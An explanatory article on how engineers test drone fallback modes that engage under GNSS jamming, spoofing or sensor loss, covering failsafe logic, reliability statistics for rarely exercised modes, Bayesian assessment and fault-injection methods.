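# Testing fallback modes that engage only under jamming, sensor loss or attack

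## What a fallback mode is and why it is hard to test

A fallback mode is a different, usually less capable way of operating that a system switches to when its normal mode fails or can no longer be trusted. In many cars, for example, the engine computer limits power after certain engine faults so that the driver can still reach a garage. Because a fallback mode runs only when something has gone wrong, its designers rarely see it work and need another way to find out whether it does.

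One example is a survey drone, a small multi-rotor aircraft that photographs farmland along a planned route. It steers by satellite navigation and is linked to its pilot by radio. If it loses both, it holds its position using a downward-facing camera and inertial sensors (accelerometers and gyroscopes, which measure its own motion), waits briefly for the signals to return, and then lands where it is. Real autopilots do something similar. *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, from the manual for the open-source autopilot PX4, describes a sequence of responses for a drone that loses its position in autonomous flight. The drone first tries to return home, which requires a valid global position. If it can't, it lands, which requires at least a local position estimate. If it has no position estimate at all, it descends.

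A system is in degraded conditions when its sensors, links, power or other inputs are missing, weakened or false. The trigger is the condition, as the system detects it, that switches the fallback on. A demand is an occasion on which the system needs the fallback, whether or not it detects the need. Trigger and demand do not always occur together, so a drone can fail to start a fallback it needs, or land in a field when nothing is wrong. Testers would most like to know the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the fallback does not do its job when the system needs it.

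### Fallback, failover, retry and safe stop

In *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, Jacob Gabrielson, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, distinguishes several responses to failure. A retry performs the failed action again, failover performs it on another copy of the same mechanism, and fallback uses a different mechanism. On the drone, a satellite receiver that loses its signals and searches for them again is retrying. Switching from a broken receiver to an identical one is failover, and switching to the camera is fallback.

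The distinction matters because failover to an identical receiver protects the drone against a broken part but not against jamming. A jammer that blocks one receiver also blocks the one beside it. A camera does not depend on the radio band, but it has its own weaknesses and has been used for far less flying time.

Gabrielson defines a fallback as achieving the same result as the normal mechanism, but fallbacks on vehicles usually do less. The survey drone's fallback, for example, ends the survey and provides only a controlled descent.

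A fallback mode is different from a plain safe stop, in which the machine stops acting and stays in a harmless state, as a bench saw does when its motor cuts out. A drone in the air has no such state. PX4 has a kill switch that stops all the motors at once, but according to the manual, a flying vehicle will then start to fall. The drone has to keep flying, with fewer sensors than usual, until it reaches somewhere it can stop safely.

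### Jamming, spoofing and sensor loss

In satellite navigation (GNSS), which includes the American GPS, each satellite broadcasts where it is and when it sent the signal. A receiver uses the signal's delay to work out its distance from the satellite. With four satellites, it can calculate its own position and correct its clock.

Satellite navigation signals are extremely weak when they arrive. The United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs slides *GNSS, How it Works and Applications* describe a transmitter of about 30 watts, 23,000 km away, and compare receiving its signal to seeing a light bulb at that distance. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so a transmitter 1 km from the receiver has an advantage of 23,000², or roughly half a billion, from distance alone. The signal from a mobile phone 1 km away, transmitting at a watt or less, arrives over a million times stronger than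 the satellite's. Phone networks can also raise their power when reception is poor, which the satellites cannot do.

Even without jamming, the natural noise in a GPS receiver is stronger than the signal. UNOOSA's *Proliferation of GPS/GNSS Jammer Devices* gives the specified minimum for the civilian GPS signal as −158.5 dBW, about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts, and the noise of a receiver as about −201 dBW per hertz. Over the roughly 2 MHz that the signal occupies, the noise totals about −138 dBW, roughly a hundred times the signal. The receiver can still detect the signal because every satellite repeats its own known code each millisecond, and matching the incoming mixture against that code recombines the signal's spread-out energy.

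Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise so that the receiver loses it. Engineers measure signal quality as C/N₀, the power of the carrier wave divided by the noise in each hertz, and jamming turns this into C/(N₀ + I), where I is the added interference. With the figures above, C/N₀ starts at 42.5 dB-Hz. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (Kriezis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes 27 dB-Hz as the baseline for a healthy signal. To push the signal down to that level, a jammer has to raise the total noise about 35-fold. Because the original noise is so faint, even a modest transmitter on the ground can deny service over a wide area, as *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) points out. *Recognising, mitigating and adapting to GNSS interference (jamming or spoofing)*, from Australia's aviation regulator, CASA, lists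 radars, microwave links and solar activity among the accidental causes of interference.

Spoofing sends false signals that a receiver accepts as real, so the receiver keeps reporting a position, but the wrong one. This matters for a fallback because jamming makes a navigation system switch to another mode, as *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) notes, whereas successful spoofing leaves it in the normal mode with bad data. But when a spoofer captures a receiver only partly, the effects resemble jamming, according to *GPS Jamming and GPS Spoofing* (2026), a manual page from the avionics maker Garmin.

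Sensor loss covers the drone's other inputs. Radio noise on the satellite band does not disturb an accelerometer, but the drone's software has to add up acceleration twice to get a position. A constant acceleration error *b* therefore grows into a position error of ½*bt*² after time *t*. An error of 0.05 m/s² puts the drone 2.5 metres out after ten seconds and 90 metres out after a minute. A steady gyroscope error is worse in the long run. It tilts the software's estimate of "down", so the software counts part of gravity as sideways acceleration, and the position error grows with the cube of time. Catherine Mignone gives the same quadratic or cubic growth in the Belfer Center's *Navigating Without GPS*. Small drones can use an inertial position only very briefly. INAV's *GPS Failsafe and Glitch Protection*, the manual of a hobbyist autopilot, allows about 1.5 seconds before the position becomes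 useless for holding still.

This is why the drone has a camera. Software follows visible features on the ground from one frame to the next and infers the drone's movement from them. The method needs light and visible features to follow.

### Four steps, each of which can fail

The drone's fallback has four things to do: detect the trigger, switch over, fly in the fallback, and return to normal.

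The autopilot described in ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* detects problems by comparing its sensors with one another. If the satellite position jumps while the accelerometers register no sudden acceleration, confidence in the position falls. The failsafe triggers when two of three such measures (for compass, position and velocity) stay past a threshold for one second. The threshold is hard to set because a tolerant one lets a drone with a bad position fly further away before it lands, and a strict one can force a landing in the middle of a sharp manoeuvre. A spoofer who shifts the position slowly causes little disagreement for these checks to detect. The software rejects satellite positions that disagree too much with its own prediction, but if the disagreement lasts, usually for about seven seconds, it resets its estimate to the satellite position. That is sensible when the inertial sensors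 have drifted, but under spoofing the survey drone may adopt the false position and photograph the neighbour's land without the fallback ever starting.

Suppose instead that the drone detects both losses. Its rule for a lost radio link is to fly home, and its rule for lost navigation is to land. If it follows the link rule, it sets off for a home it cannot locate. PX4 guards against this by taking the more severe of two competing actions, and by dropping to a simpler mode when the preferred one lacks its inputs. The logic is sound, but the part that resolves such conflicts runs only when two faults coincide. Timing also causes problems. Under manual control, a PX4 vehicle that loses its link keeps flying on the last stick position until a timeout expires. By default, it then hovers for a set delay so that the user can override the failsafe, but the user cannot do this while the link is down.

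The fallback can also fail after a successful switch. If the drone is over a lake at dusk, the water offers no fixed features and the light is fading. *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Autonomous Decision-Making for Cooperative UAVs* (2025) reports that camera-based motion tracking loses accuracy in feature-poor and dark scenes. Left with only its inertial sensors, the drone could drift towards the trees while its software reports a steady hover. Less obvious problems also cause navigation errors. The winners of a contest for drones without satellite navigation report in *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025) that drift rose sharply when the vibration damping of their camera and inertial unit failed, and that compasses were unreliable near buildings and reinforced concrete. The PX4 feature most similar to the survey drone's fallback is still labelled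 "experimental" in PX4's *GNSS-Degraded & Denied Flight ("Dead-Reckoning" Mode)*, with a note about limited real-world testing.

A recovery rule sets what must be true before a system leaves the fallback and regains its normal permissions. When satellite signals come back, the drone's position estimate may have drifted several metres, and PX4 warns that blending the estimate with the returning signals can cause jerky movements. Beside a radio mast, a sudden correction of a few metres could cause a crash. The returning signal may also be false, and the effects of spoofing can outlast the spoofing itself, according to US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance reproduced in the RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026). Under one of PX4's satellite failsafes, the mission resumes if the fault clears during the initial hover, but once the drone has begun to return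 or land, it continues doing so even if the fault clears. This stops an intermittent signal from switching the drone back and forth, but a fault that lasts slightly longer than the hover ends the flight.

### Four problems for the tester

Fallback modes are rarely needed in normal operation. A survey drone may work for years without losing both signals at once, so its operator sees almost no natural trials, while a convincing estimate can require many. Bugs can also go unnoticed because the fallback code seldom runs. AWS gives the example of a backup routine for a computer that runs out of memory. Years may pass before memory runs out at the moment that activates the routine, and by then the engineers who wrote it will likely have forgotten how it works.

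The conditions that trigger a fallback mode are often expensive or illegal to create. GPS jammers are illegal in Australia, according to the science magazine Cosmos. Regulators have reason to care because GPS signals are weak, so a test that jams one drone can also jam other receivers for some distance around. Organised live trials exist, such as Norway's Jammertest, where Kriezis and colleagues validated their detector, but a manufacturer cannot hold one whenever its software changes. The cheaper substitute is fault injection, deliberately creating a fault or its signs to see how the system responds. A tester can unplug the drone's satellite antenna on a bench, but the receiver then gets no signal, whereas a jammed receiver gets a flood of noise. The radio link also keeps working, though a real attacker might disrupt it at the same time. AWS raises the same objection to simulated memory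 faults. It is easy to make one request for memory fail, but hard to reproduce a machine that is short of memory everywhere at just the right moment.

Fallback modes are also hard to test because an attacker can choose when to strike, such as when a drone is over water with the sun in its camera. A tester who samples conditions at random will estimate how the fallback performs in average bad conditions, not in the ones an attacker would pick. The attacker can also combine methods. ASSURE's *Mitigating GPS and ADS-B Risks for UAS* (2023), a study by four universities for the FAA, explains that a jammed receiver is easier to spoof because it accepts whatever satellite-like signals it can find. The subtlest attack it describes copies the real signals in code, timing and strength, then slightly exceeds their power, leaving no break in tracking for an ordinary receiver to detect. But Kriezis and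 colleagues observe that most real spoofing so far has covered wide areas without targeting any one receiver, and that such attacks are easier to recognise because their power cannot look right everywhere at once. Coping with these broad attacks is therefore an easier test than coping with one aimed at a particular drone.

Last, a single cause may disable both the normal system and its backup, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The wiring diagram shows that the survey drone's camera and satellite receiver share a battery and a computer. Dependence through data is harder to see. In simulation, ASSURE tested a method that finds position by matching magnetic measurements to a map, and found that this backup for GPS still depended on GPS, because it relied on an inertial estimate guided mainly by GPS measurements. PX4's dead-reckoning mode likewise needs a reliable satellite signal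 when the drone starts up, so it can cover a signal loss in mid-flight but cannot help a drone that is jammed before take-off.

A long record of uneventful flights provides little evidence about how well a fallback mode works. Ten thousand hours in which neither signal failed test only the normal mode. The record may even hide occasions when the fallback was needed, because if a drone followed a false signal slightly off course without triggering anything, the log shows a normal flight. The hours also come from the places and weather in which the operator prefers to fly. The absence of attacks so far reflects attackers' lack of interest more than the drone's ability to withstand them. A shared dependence on satellites also improves the figures, because satellite signals steadily correct the position estimate while they are available, and it looks excellent until the corrections stop.

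Ordinary flights can provide more evidence than this, within limits. AWS recommends running both mechanisms continuously and treating either answer as valid, though it concedes that this is really failover. The survey drone can partly follow this advice by calculating a camera-only position on every flight and comparing that track afterwards with its normal one, which uses satellite data. This gives good evidence of how the camera performs over fields in daylight, but it does not test the effects of jamming, the decision to switch or the landing.

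## How many tests a rarely used mode needs

An operator learns little about a fallback from ordinary flights, so testers have to create demands on purpose. How many they need depends on the failure probability the operator can accept. That depends in turn on how often the drone needs its fallback and how much damage a failure does:

expected harm per flight hour = (demands per hour) × (probability of failure on demand) × (harm per failure)

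Suppose the survey drone meets jamming once per 1,000 flight hours, its fallback fails on 1% of those occasions, and each failure destroys a $20,000 aircraft. The operator can expect one crash per 100,000 flight hours, at an average cost of 20 cents per hour. Multiplying the averages gives the wrong answer if the three quantities rise and fall together. If jamming is most common near a port, where a falling drone is also most likely to hit someone, the operator should calculate the expected loss for the port separately.

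The probability of failure on demand also depends on where the drone flies. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, borrows a definition from older work on safety software. It averages over the operational profile, which is the set of demands a user will meet, each with its probability:

probability of failure on demand = Σ P(*x*) × F(*x*)

Here P(*x*) is the probability that the next demand is of type *x*, and F(*x*) is 1 if the system fails on it and 0 if it does not. F(*x*) can be a fraction where wind or other chance effects matter. Say the fallback fails on 0.1% of demands over fields, 1% over woodland and 10% over water. An operator whose demands are 80% fields, 15% woodland and 5% water has an overall failure rate of 0.73%. Another operator, who inspects reservoirs and has half of all demands over water, has a failure rate above 5% with the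 same drone and software.

### Counting clean trials

Suppose the fallback fails on a fraction *p* of demands. If the trials are independent, the chance that *n* of them all succeed is (1−*p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants to rule out a *p* of 1% picks *n* so that a fallback this bad would pass only 5% of the time:

(1−*p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1−*p*)

For small *p*, ln(1−*p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so *n* is about 3/*p*. Equivalently, *n* trials without a failure put an upper limit of about 3/*n* on *p*. For *p* = 0.01 the exact solution is just over 298, so the tester needs 299 trials without a failure.

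At one demand per 1,000 flight hours, 299 natural demands would take 299,000 hours, or 34 years of non-stop flying. If the tester can force each demand in a ten-minute test, 299 forced demands take about 50 hours.

| Failure probability to rule out | Clean demands needed | Flight hours if jamming comes naturally | Hours if each test takes ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 29,000 | 5 |
| 1% | 299 | 299,000 | 50 |
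| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3.0 million | 499 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 30 million | 4,993 |

Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that 95% confidence in a calculation like this typically means that software worse than the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It does not mean that this particular fallback is 95% likely to be good enough. To work out that probability, the tester would also need a judgement, made before testing, of how good the fallback was likely to be.

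A fallback that barely meets the target will almost certainly fail this test. Even a fallback with a true failure probability of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. At 0.1%, it has about one chance in four of failing at least once. A tester who allows for one failure needs 473 trials to support the same 1% limit, and should choose that plan in advance. Adding trials after a bad result until the figures look acceptable makes the stated confidence too high.

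### What makes a trial count

Forcing the demand cuts testing time by a factor of 6,000, but only if a forced demand resembles a natural one. Zhao lists four conditions for treating test results like coin tosses: the tests must follow the operational profile, the configuration must stay fixed, the system must reset between demands, and the tester must be able to recognise a failure. The last condition means the tester can't rely on the drone's own log, which can show a steady hover while the drone is drifting.

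Starting the fallback by command skips detection, so 299 commanded landings don't show how often the drone would fail to detect that it needs the fallback.

Independence is harder to arrange than it looks. A tester who flies all 299 trials over one field on one bright afternoon has repeated nearly the same trial. Salako and Zhao model this with two numbers, the overall failure probability *x* and the probability λ that one failure follows another. If λ equals *x*, the trials are independent. If λ is larger, failures come in runs, and so do successes. The chance of *n* clean trials is then

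(1−*x*) × [1 − (1−λ)*x*/(1−*x*)]ⁿ⁻¹

A fallback that fails on 1% of demands, with failures in runs of ten on average (λ = 0.9), has a 73% chance of passing 299 trials in a row, compared with 5% if the trials were independent. If λ = 1, every trial repeats the result of the one before, so the chance of passing every trial stays at 99% however many trials the tester runs.

Salako and Zhao also considered an assessor who gives a 5% chance to this kind of clustering and another 5% to results that tend to alternate. As clean tests accumulate, the lowest confidence consistent with those doubts rises, peaks, and then falls towards zero. The fall makes sense because a tester would also see a very long run of successes if the tests were too easy or if nobody was detecting the failures. Trials at other sites, at other times of day and with other equipment can remove that suspicion, but more trials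 of the same kind cannot.

Zhao separates tests that look for faults, as in ordinary debugging, from tests that estimate how often a system will fail in use. Ten failures in 100 trials at dusk over a lake help identify what to fix, but 10% is not the drone's probability of failure on demand unless the drone always flies in those conditions.

### Hidden faults and periodic tests

Some faults appear long after the acceptance tests. If the connector to the drone's downward camera corrodes in March, the drone may fly normally by satellite navigation until jamming exposes the fault in October. Engineers look for such hidden faults with proof tests, in which they periodically exercise the backup and repair it if it doesn't work.

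IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, classes protection that is seldom needed as low-demand mode. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, states that under the 2001 edition, demands must come at most once a year and at most twice as often as proof tests. A drone that flies 500 hours a year and meets jamming once per 1,000 hours needs its fallback mode once every two years, so the mode qualifies if the drone's owner tests it at least that often.

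If hidden faults arise in the backup at a rate λ per hour (a different λ from the one for clustering), the probability that one is present *t* hours after a successful test is about λ*t*. This probability rises from zero just after a test to λ*T* just before the next, where *T* is the interval between tests. The average probability that the backup is broken when a demand arrives at a random moment is therefore λ*T*/2.

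With λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is one fault in about eleven years, a yearly test (*T* = 8,760 hours) gives an average of 4.4%. A monthly test (730 hours) gives 0.37%. An operator cannot meet a 1% limit with yearly tests, even if the fallback software is perfect. Monthly tests leave about 0.6 percentage points for everything else that might go wrong.

A proof test helps only with the parts it exercises. HSE gives the example of a shut-off valve with 0.016 dangerous faults per year in a plant that shuts down for a full test every four years. The valve's average failure probability is 0.016 × 4/2 = 0.032. Adding a partial test every three months, which moves the valve without fully closing it, lowers the average to 0.015, because it can reveal faults that make up 0.009 of the yearly rate. Running the partial test every hour would hardly lower it further, because the faults that only the full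 test can find contribute 0.014. On the drone, a monthly bench check with the satellite antenna unplugged might exercise the switch to the camera but not the landing, so faults in the landing would go undetected until a less frequent flight test.

Proof tests do little about software bugs, which are present from the first day and do not accumulate with time. A monthly test that repeats the same easy landing will pass every month if the bug affects only landings in a crosswind. The total probability of failure on demand is roughly λ*T*/2 for the connector, plus the share of demands that the software mishandles. The connector needs one brief test each month, while each version of the software needs a large, varied set of trials.

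### How far testing can go

A fallback has milder requirements than a system that must work all the time. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. That implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours, or over a million years. Even with 10,000 computers running side by side, a tester would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

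Their argument has an exception that matters for fallbacks, because a system that rarely receives inputs in service needs far less test time if a tester can supply them quickly. For tests that take a tenth of a second each, Butler and Finelli calculated that the expected time to the first failure on test is 1.14 million years if the system receives ten inputs per second in service, and 16 days if it receives one per month. They set this case aside because systems that rarely receive inputs usually also take longer to process each one, and because such systems were outside their subject.

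A drone's fallback gets only part of the benefit. Jamming is rare, but a realistic test takes ten minutes, so Butler and Finelli's 16 days of testing would become about 260 years. The operator needs fewer tests mainly because the reliability requirement is lower. If the fallback may fail on 1% of demands and is needed once per 1,000 hours, the limit is one failure per 100,000 hours. To meet a limit of one failure per billion hours with the same amount of jamming, it could fail on no more than one demand in a million. Under the 3/*p* rule, showing this would take three million trials without a failure, or 57 years of continuous ten-minute tests.

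Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derive a similar limit differently. They start from an observer who knows nothing about a program's failure rate. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, this observer should put the probability of surviving a further *t* hours at *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only one half. Roughly the same holds for demands, so 299 failure-free trials justify about even odds that the next 299 will also be failure-free.

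Fixing bugs as they appear does not remove the need for long testing. Littlewood and Strigini give data from tests of a command and control system whose programmers corrected it after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total test time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. The frequent bugs show up early, leaving many rare ones. In one set of large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running.

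Both papers are more than thirty years old, but their arithmetic still holds on faster computers because it concerns how much information a clean test contains. Simulation makes many more trials practical, but it raises the question of whether the simulator is right. Designers can also choose targets that testing can reach. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear industry guidelines did not allow anyone to assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. Assessors of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, used a target of 10⁻⁴ for one of its parts. Salako and Zhao put the number of test demands needed for 99% confidence in that part at between 10⁴ and 10⁵, and the formula for clean trials gives 46,050.

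### Using other evidence without overusing it

Tests are rarely the only evidence. The drone's developers may have reviewed the code, reused a proven landing routine or flown an earlier version for years. Bayesian methods can take this evidence into account. An assessor describes the plausible values of *p* before testing as a probability distribution, called a prior, and updates it with the test results. The danger is that a confident prior can influence the conclusion more than the tests do. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants even odds that a system will survive a million hours, but will test it for only a thousand, must more or less believe this before testing starts.

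Researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference partly in response to this danger. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, such as a 90% probability that *p* is below 0.001. The method then finds the worst result across all priors that fit those beliefs.

Assuming less about the prior can greatly increase the number of tests needed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, begin with a uniform prior, in which every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. With this prior, an assessor needs 4,602 demands without a failure to justify 99% confidence that the next 46 will all succeed. They then keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of *p*, and let the rest of its shape be as unfavourable as possible. The requirement rises to between 39,294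 and 46,861, depending on where they draw the boundary between the upper two ranges. The smooth shape of the uniform prior, for which an assessor may have no evidence, therefore cuts the requirement by about nine-tenths.

Salako and Muhammad also consider what to do after a failure. They cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing that, once the bug is fixed, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the fix made no difference than to follow the natural policy of restarting the count from zero. Under the more cautious policy, a single failure raises the total number of demands needed for the same claim from 4,602 to 9,229 with the uniform prior, and from 46,861 to 52,320 with one of the conservative priors.

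That caution applies even when the programmer has plainly found the bug. A software change, even one meant as an improvement, weakens the earlier evidence because the old trials tested a different program. An update that helps the camera track fields in daylight might also delay the switch to the camera by a second. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do.

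Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, quantify the loss. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the old version's *p* is at most 0.001, and 90% sure that the new version is no worse than the old. In the worst case, the 1% and 10% doubts do not overlap, so the assessor can be only 89% sure that both beliefs are right. In the remaining 11%, the new version could fail every time. The worst-case average for *p* is therefore 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.001, or about 0.11, which is about a hundred times the old limit.

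New tests quickly reduce the worst case. After ten demands without a failure it is about 0.005, because a version that nearly always fails would be very unlikely to pass them all. After a thousand it is 0.00104. More tests never bring it below 0.001 unless the assessor can also give some probability to both versions being free of faults. A short test campaign after each update therefore lets a drone maker recover most of the lost confidence, provided the evidence for the old version was strong and the maker has real grounds for believing the new one is no worse.

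### Making rare failures less rare

Random testing wastes most runs on conditions in which the fallback works. Importance sampling tests the risky conditions more often than they occur, then gives those results less weight to compensate. Zhao notes that this lets a tester look for failures and still get an unbiased estimate of the failure probability, as long as the sampling assumptions are right.

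For example, suppose one demand in 1,000 comes at dusk over water, where the fallback fails half the time, and that it never fails elsewhere. The true failure probability is 0.0005, so 200 random trials would most likely find no failures. If the tester instead runs 100 of the 200 trials at dusk over water, these conditions make up half of the tests but only a thousandth of real demands, so each result there gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 50 trials fail, and the estimate is 50 × 0.002/200 = 0.0005, with a standard error of about 10% of that value. It would take about 200,000 random trials to be as precise.

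Errors in the weights carry over to the estimate. If dusk flights over water are ten times as common as the tester believes, the estimate is ten times too low. The method also concentrates on dangers that somebody has already thought of. Each of the 100 trials in ordinary conditions carries a weight of nearly 2, so a single unexpected failure at noon over a field would raise the estimate from 0.0005 to about 0.01. If the trials happen to miss that problem, the tester can't detect it from the small standard error.

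Splitting suits failures that develop in stages, such as a drone drifting steadily further from its landing spot. The tester simulates 1,000 descents and saves the state of each one that drifts past 2 metres. If 100 do, the tester starts 1,000 new simulations from copies of those saved states, with fresh random gusts, and counts how many reach 4 metres. Two more stages count how many reach 8 metres and then how many hit the trees. If one run in ten gets through each stage, the estimated probability of hitting the trees is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. The 4,000 short simulations are at best about as precise as 280,000 complete ones without splitting.

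Splitting should be done in simulation, because a tester cannot copy a real drone in mid-air together with its wind and momentum. It also requires some measure of how close a run has come to failing. Drift provides one, but many software bugs do not. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software tends to fail on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, rather than under too much of some recognisable stress. If the landing routine crashes only when two messages arrive in the same millisecond, a run in which they arrive two milliseconds apart shows no sign of the fault and provides no intermediate stage from which to restart.

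### When somebody chooses the demand

All these methods estimate an average over demands that arrive by chance. Suppose the drone's fallback copes with everything except one interference pattern, perhaps from a jammer that pulses so that the bad readings never last long enough to set off the trigger. If one natural demand in 10,000 has this pattern, it adds 0.01 percentage points to the probability of failure on demand, a hundredth of the operator's limit. The chance that 299 random tests include the pattern is 1 − 0.9999²⁹⁹, or about 3%. Neither figure is a reason to worry if the standard is average risk.

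An attacker can buy the same model of drone, practise on it in private, and, after finding the pattern once, use it every time. If just one demand in a hundred comes from such an attacker, those demands alone use up the operator's whole 1% allowance. Random testing needs 29,956 trials, or about 5,000 hours, for a 95% chance of meeting the pattern once, and importance sampling helps only if someone already suspects pulsed jamming. The tester would do better to search deliberately for the worst case, as the attacker does.

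## Forcing the fallback on with injected faults

Fault injection can produce the hundreds of demands on the fallback that a tester needs. A simulated crash damages nothing, so the tester can also search for the conditions in which the fallback fails.

### From fault model to verdict

The tester starts with a fault model, a precise description of the fault to create. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) specify the type of fault, the condition that activates it, its duration, its severity, and the hazard they expect to follow. The tester also has to decide where in the system the fault enters. For the survey drone, the satellite position might vanish completely between the receiver and the autopilot for 90 seconds, starting as the drone turns at the end of a row, with the expected hazard that the drone drifts out of the field. Changing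 any item gives a different test. For instance, if the position freezes at its last value instead of vanishing, software that checks only whether data are arriving will miss the fault.

The next step is a fault-free reference run, called a golden run. Engineers usually need several, because small differences in timing make even simulated runs vary. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, recorded 50 golden runs of each driving scenario as a baseline. Taylor, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Avis*, used the spread between golden runs to set the alarm threshold in their tool for testing drone autopilots. At each moment, the tool compares the drone's position, acceleration and flight mode with those in every golden run. It reports a problem if the drone is further from every golden run than any two golden runs ever were from each other.

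The tester then repeats the run with the fault and compares the two runs. Without the comparison, the tester might blame the fault for a crash that would have happened anyway. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) counts a safety violation only if the car gets through the same scenario safely without the fault.

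Last, the tester classifies the outcome. The fallback may start and do its job, start and make matters worse, start when nothing called for it, or fail to start when it should. The fault may also have no visible effect. If the system never needed its fallback, the run was not a demand and provides no evidence about the fallback. The choice of alarm also affects which outcomes the tester can detect. The tool built by Taylor and colleagues accepts a drone that abandons its mission for an approved safe mode, such as returning to its launch point, as long as it makes progress in that mode. It would therefore miss a fallback that starts too readily.

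### Cause, effect or trigger flag

A tester can create the cause of a failure, its effect, or only the flag that switches the fallback on. On the drone, the cause would be radio noise, fed into the receiver by cable so that none escapes. The effect would be a satellite position that software deletes or alters on its way to the autopilot. The flag is the autopilot's own internal note that it has lost its position. Each choice exercises a different part of the fallback's work:

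| What the tester creates | Detecting the trigger | Switching over | Flying in the fallback | Returning to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio noise in the receiver | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the noise stops |
| A missing or wrong position | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| The trigger flag | No | Yes | Yes, but good data may still leak in | No |

If the tester sets only the flag that triggers the fallback, true satellite positions keep arriving, and a fallback that depends on them will seem to work.

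Taylor and colleagues inject the simplest kind of effect, in which a sensor stops communicating, the software that reads it reports the failure, and the sensor stays dead for the rest of the run. The autopilot has to react to that report, but it does not have to detect the failure itself or decide whether to use the sensor again. This is a reasonable minimum, since every drone should be able to cope with a sensor failure that is reported to it.

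Testers can also inject a fault's effect after the perception stage. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, alter the information that passes from a self-driving car's perception software to its control software. They simulated cars crossing an intersection without traffic lights, 8,695 times normally and 9,661 times with false information. The odds of a collision rose significantly when the car missed an object, had a blind region, detected an object that wasn't there, received its information late or misjudged directions by a drifting angle. A drift in a straight line brought the car closer to other vehicles but did not significantly raise the odds of hitting them. These tests suit many designs because they do not depend on which sensors a car has. But they start after perception, so they cannot show whether a real perception system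 would have noticed the fault and raised a warning.

### Error handling that nobody has run

There is good evidence that developers test failure-handling code poorly. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 user-reported failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many computers. They classed 48 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access, even though the systems were designed to prevent one broken component from causing this. In 92% of the 48, the software detected an error that need not have been serious, then handled it wrongly. The equivalent for the drone is detecting a fault correctly but failing at the next step.

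Simple tests could have caught the mistakes behind 58% of the catastrophic failures. In 35% of the failures, the error-handling code ignored the error, shut everything down for too broad a class of errors, or had a note such as "TODO" where the handling should have been. One such unfinished handler brought down a cluster of 4,000 machines. In another 23%, the code was so wrong that running it once in a test would have exposed the bug.

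Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaves out the many errors that the software handled correctly, so it does not show how often error handling works. The developers of these systems already used unit tests (automatic tests of small pieces of code) and random error injection, so these bugs had survived both. One bug in the database HBase ran its faulty code only if a server died just after taking over part of a table and another server then took its place. Random injection would seldom produce that sequence, but a test that does reach the faulty code fails every time. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend working backwards from a piece of error-handling code to construct the events that lead to it. A drone maker could do the same for each branch of the failsafe code.

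The tools for this can be simple. Gutmann's *Code Testing through Fault Injection* (2014) describes a friend who tested a widely used open-source library by making its first request for memory fail, then its second on the next run, and so on. The friend had set the script to stop after a thousand crashes, and it reached that limit. The Linux kernel documentation's *Fault injection capabilities infrastructure* describes a built-in version, in which a tester writes a number N to a file and the program's Nth call fails.

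Drone software has a similar weakness. Taylor and colleagues classified 215 bugs that users and developers reported in ArduPilot and PX4 between 2016 and 2019. Sensor faults triggered 20% of all the bugs but 40% of those that crashed the drone. Nearly half of the sensor-fault bugs appeared under default settings, so a tester could have found them by failing a sensor and watching what happened.

### Failing sensors when the flight mode changes

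Deciding when the sensor should fail is harder. A drone reads its sensors at least a thousand times a second, and any combination of them can fail at any reading. Seven sensors give 2⁷ − 1 = 127 combinations, so there are about 127,000 possible injections per second of flight, and each needs its own simulated flight.

Taylor and colleagues first inject sensor failures when the autopilot changes flight mode, such as from take-off to following waypoints, or from returning home to landing. Within one mode, the same code usually handles the same failure, so failing a sensor ten seconds later mostly repeats the result. When the mode changes, different code takes over, and developers often write failure handling with only one mode in mind.

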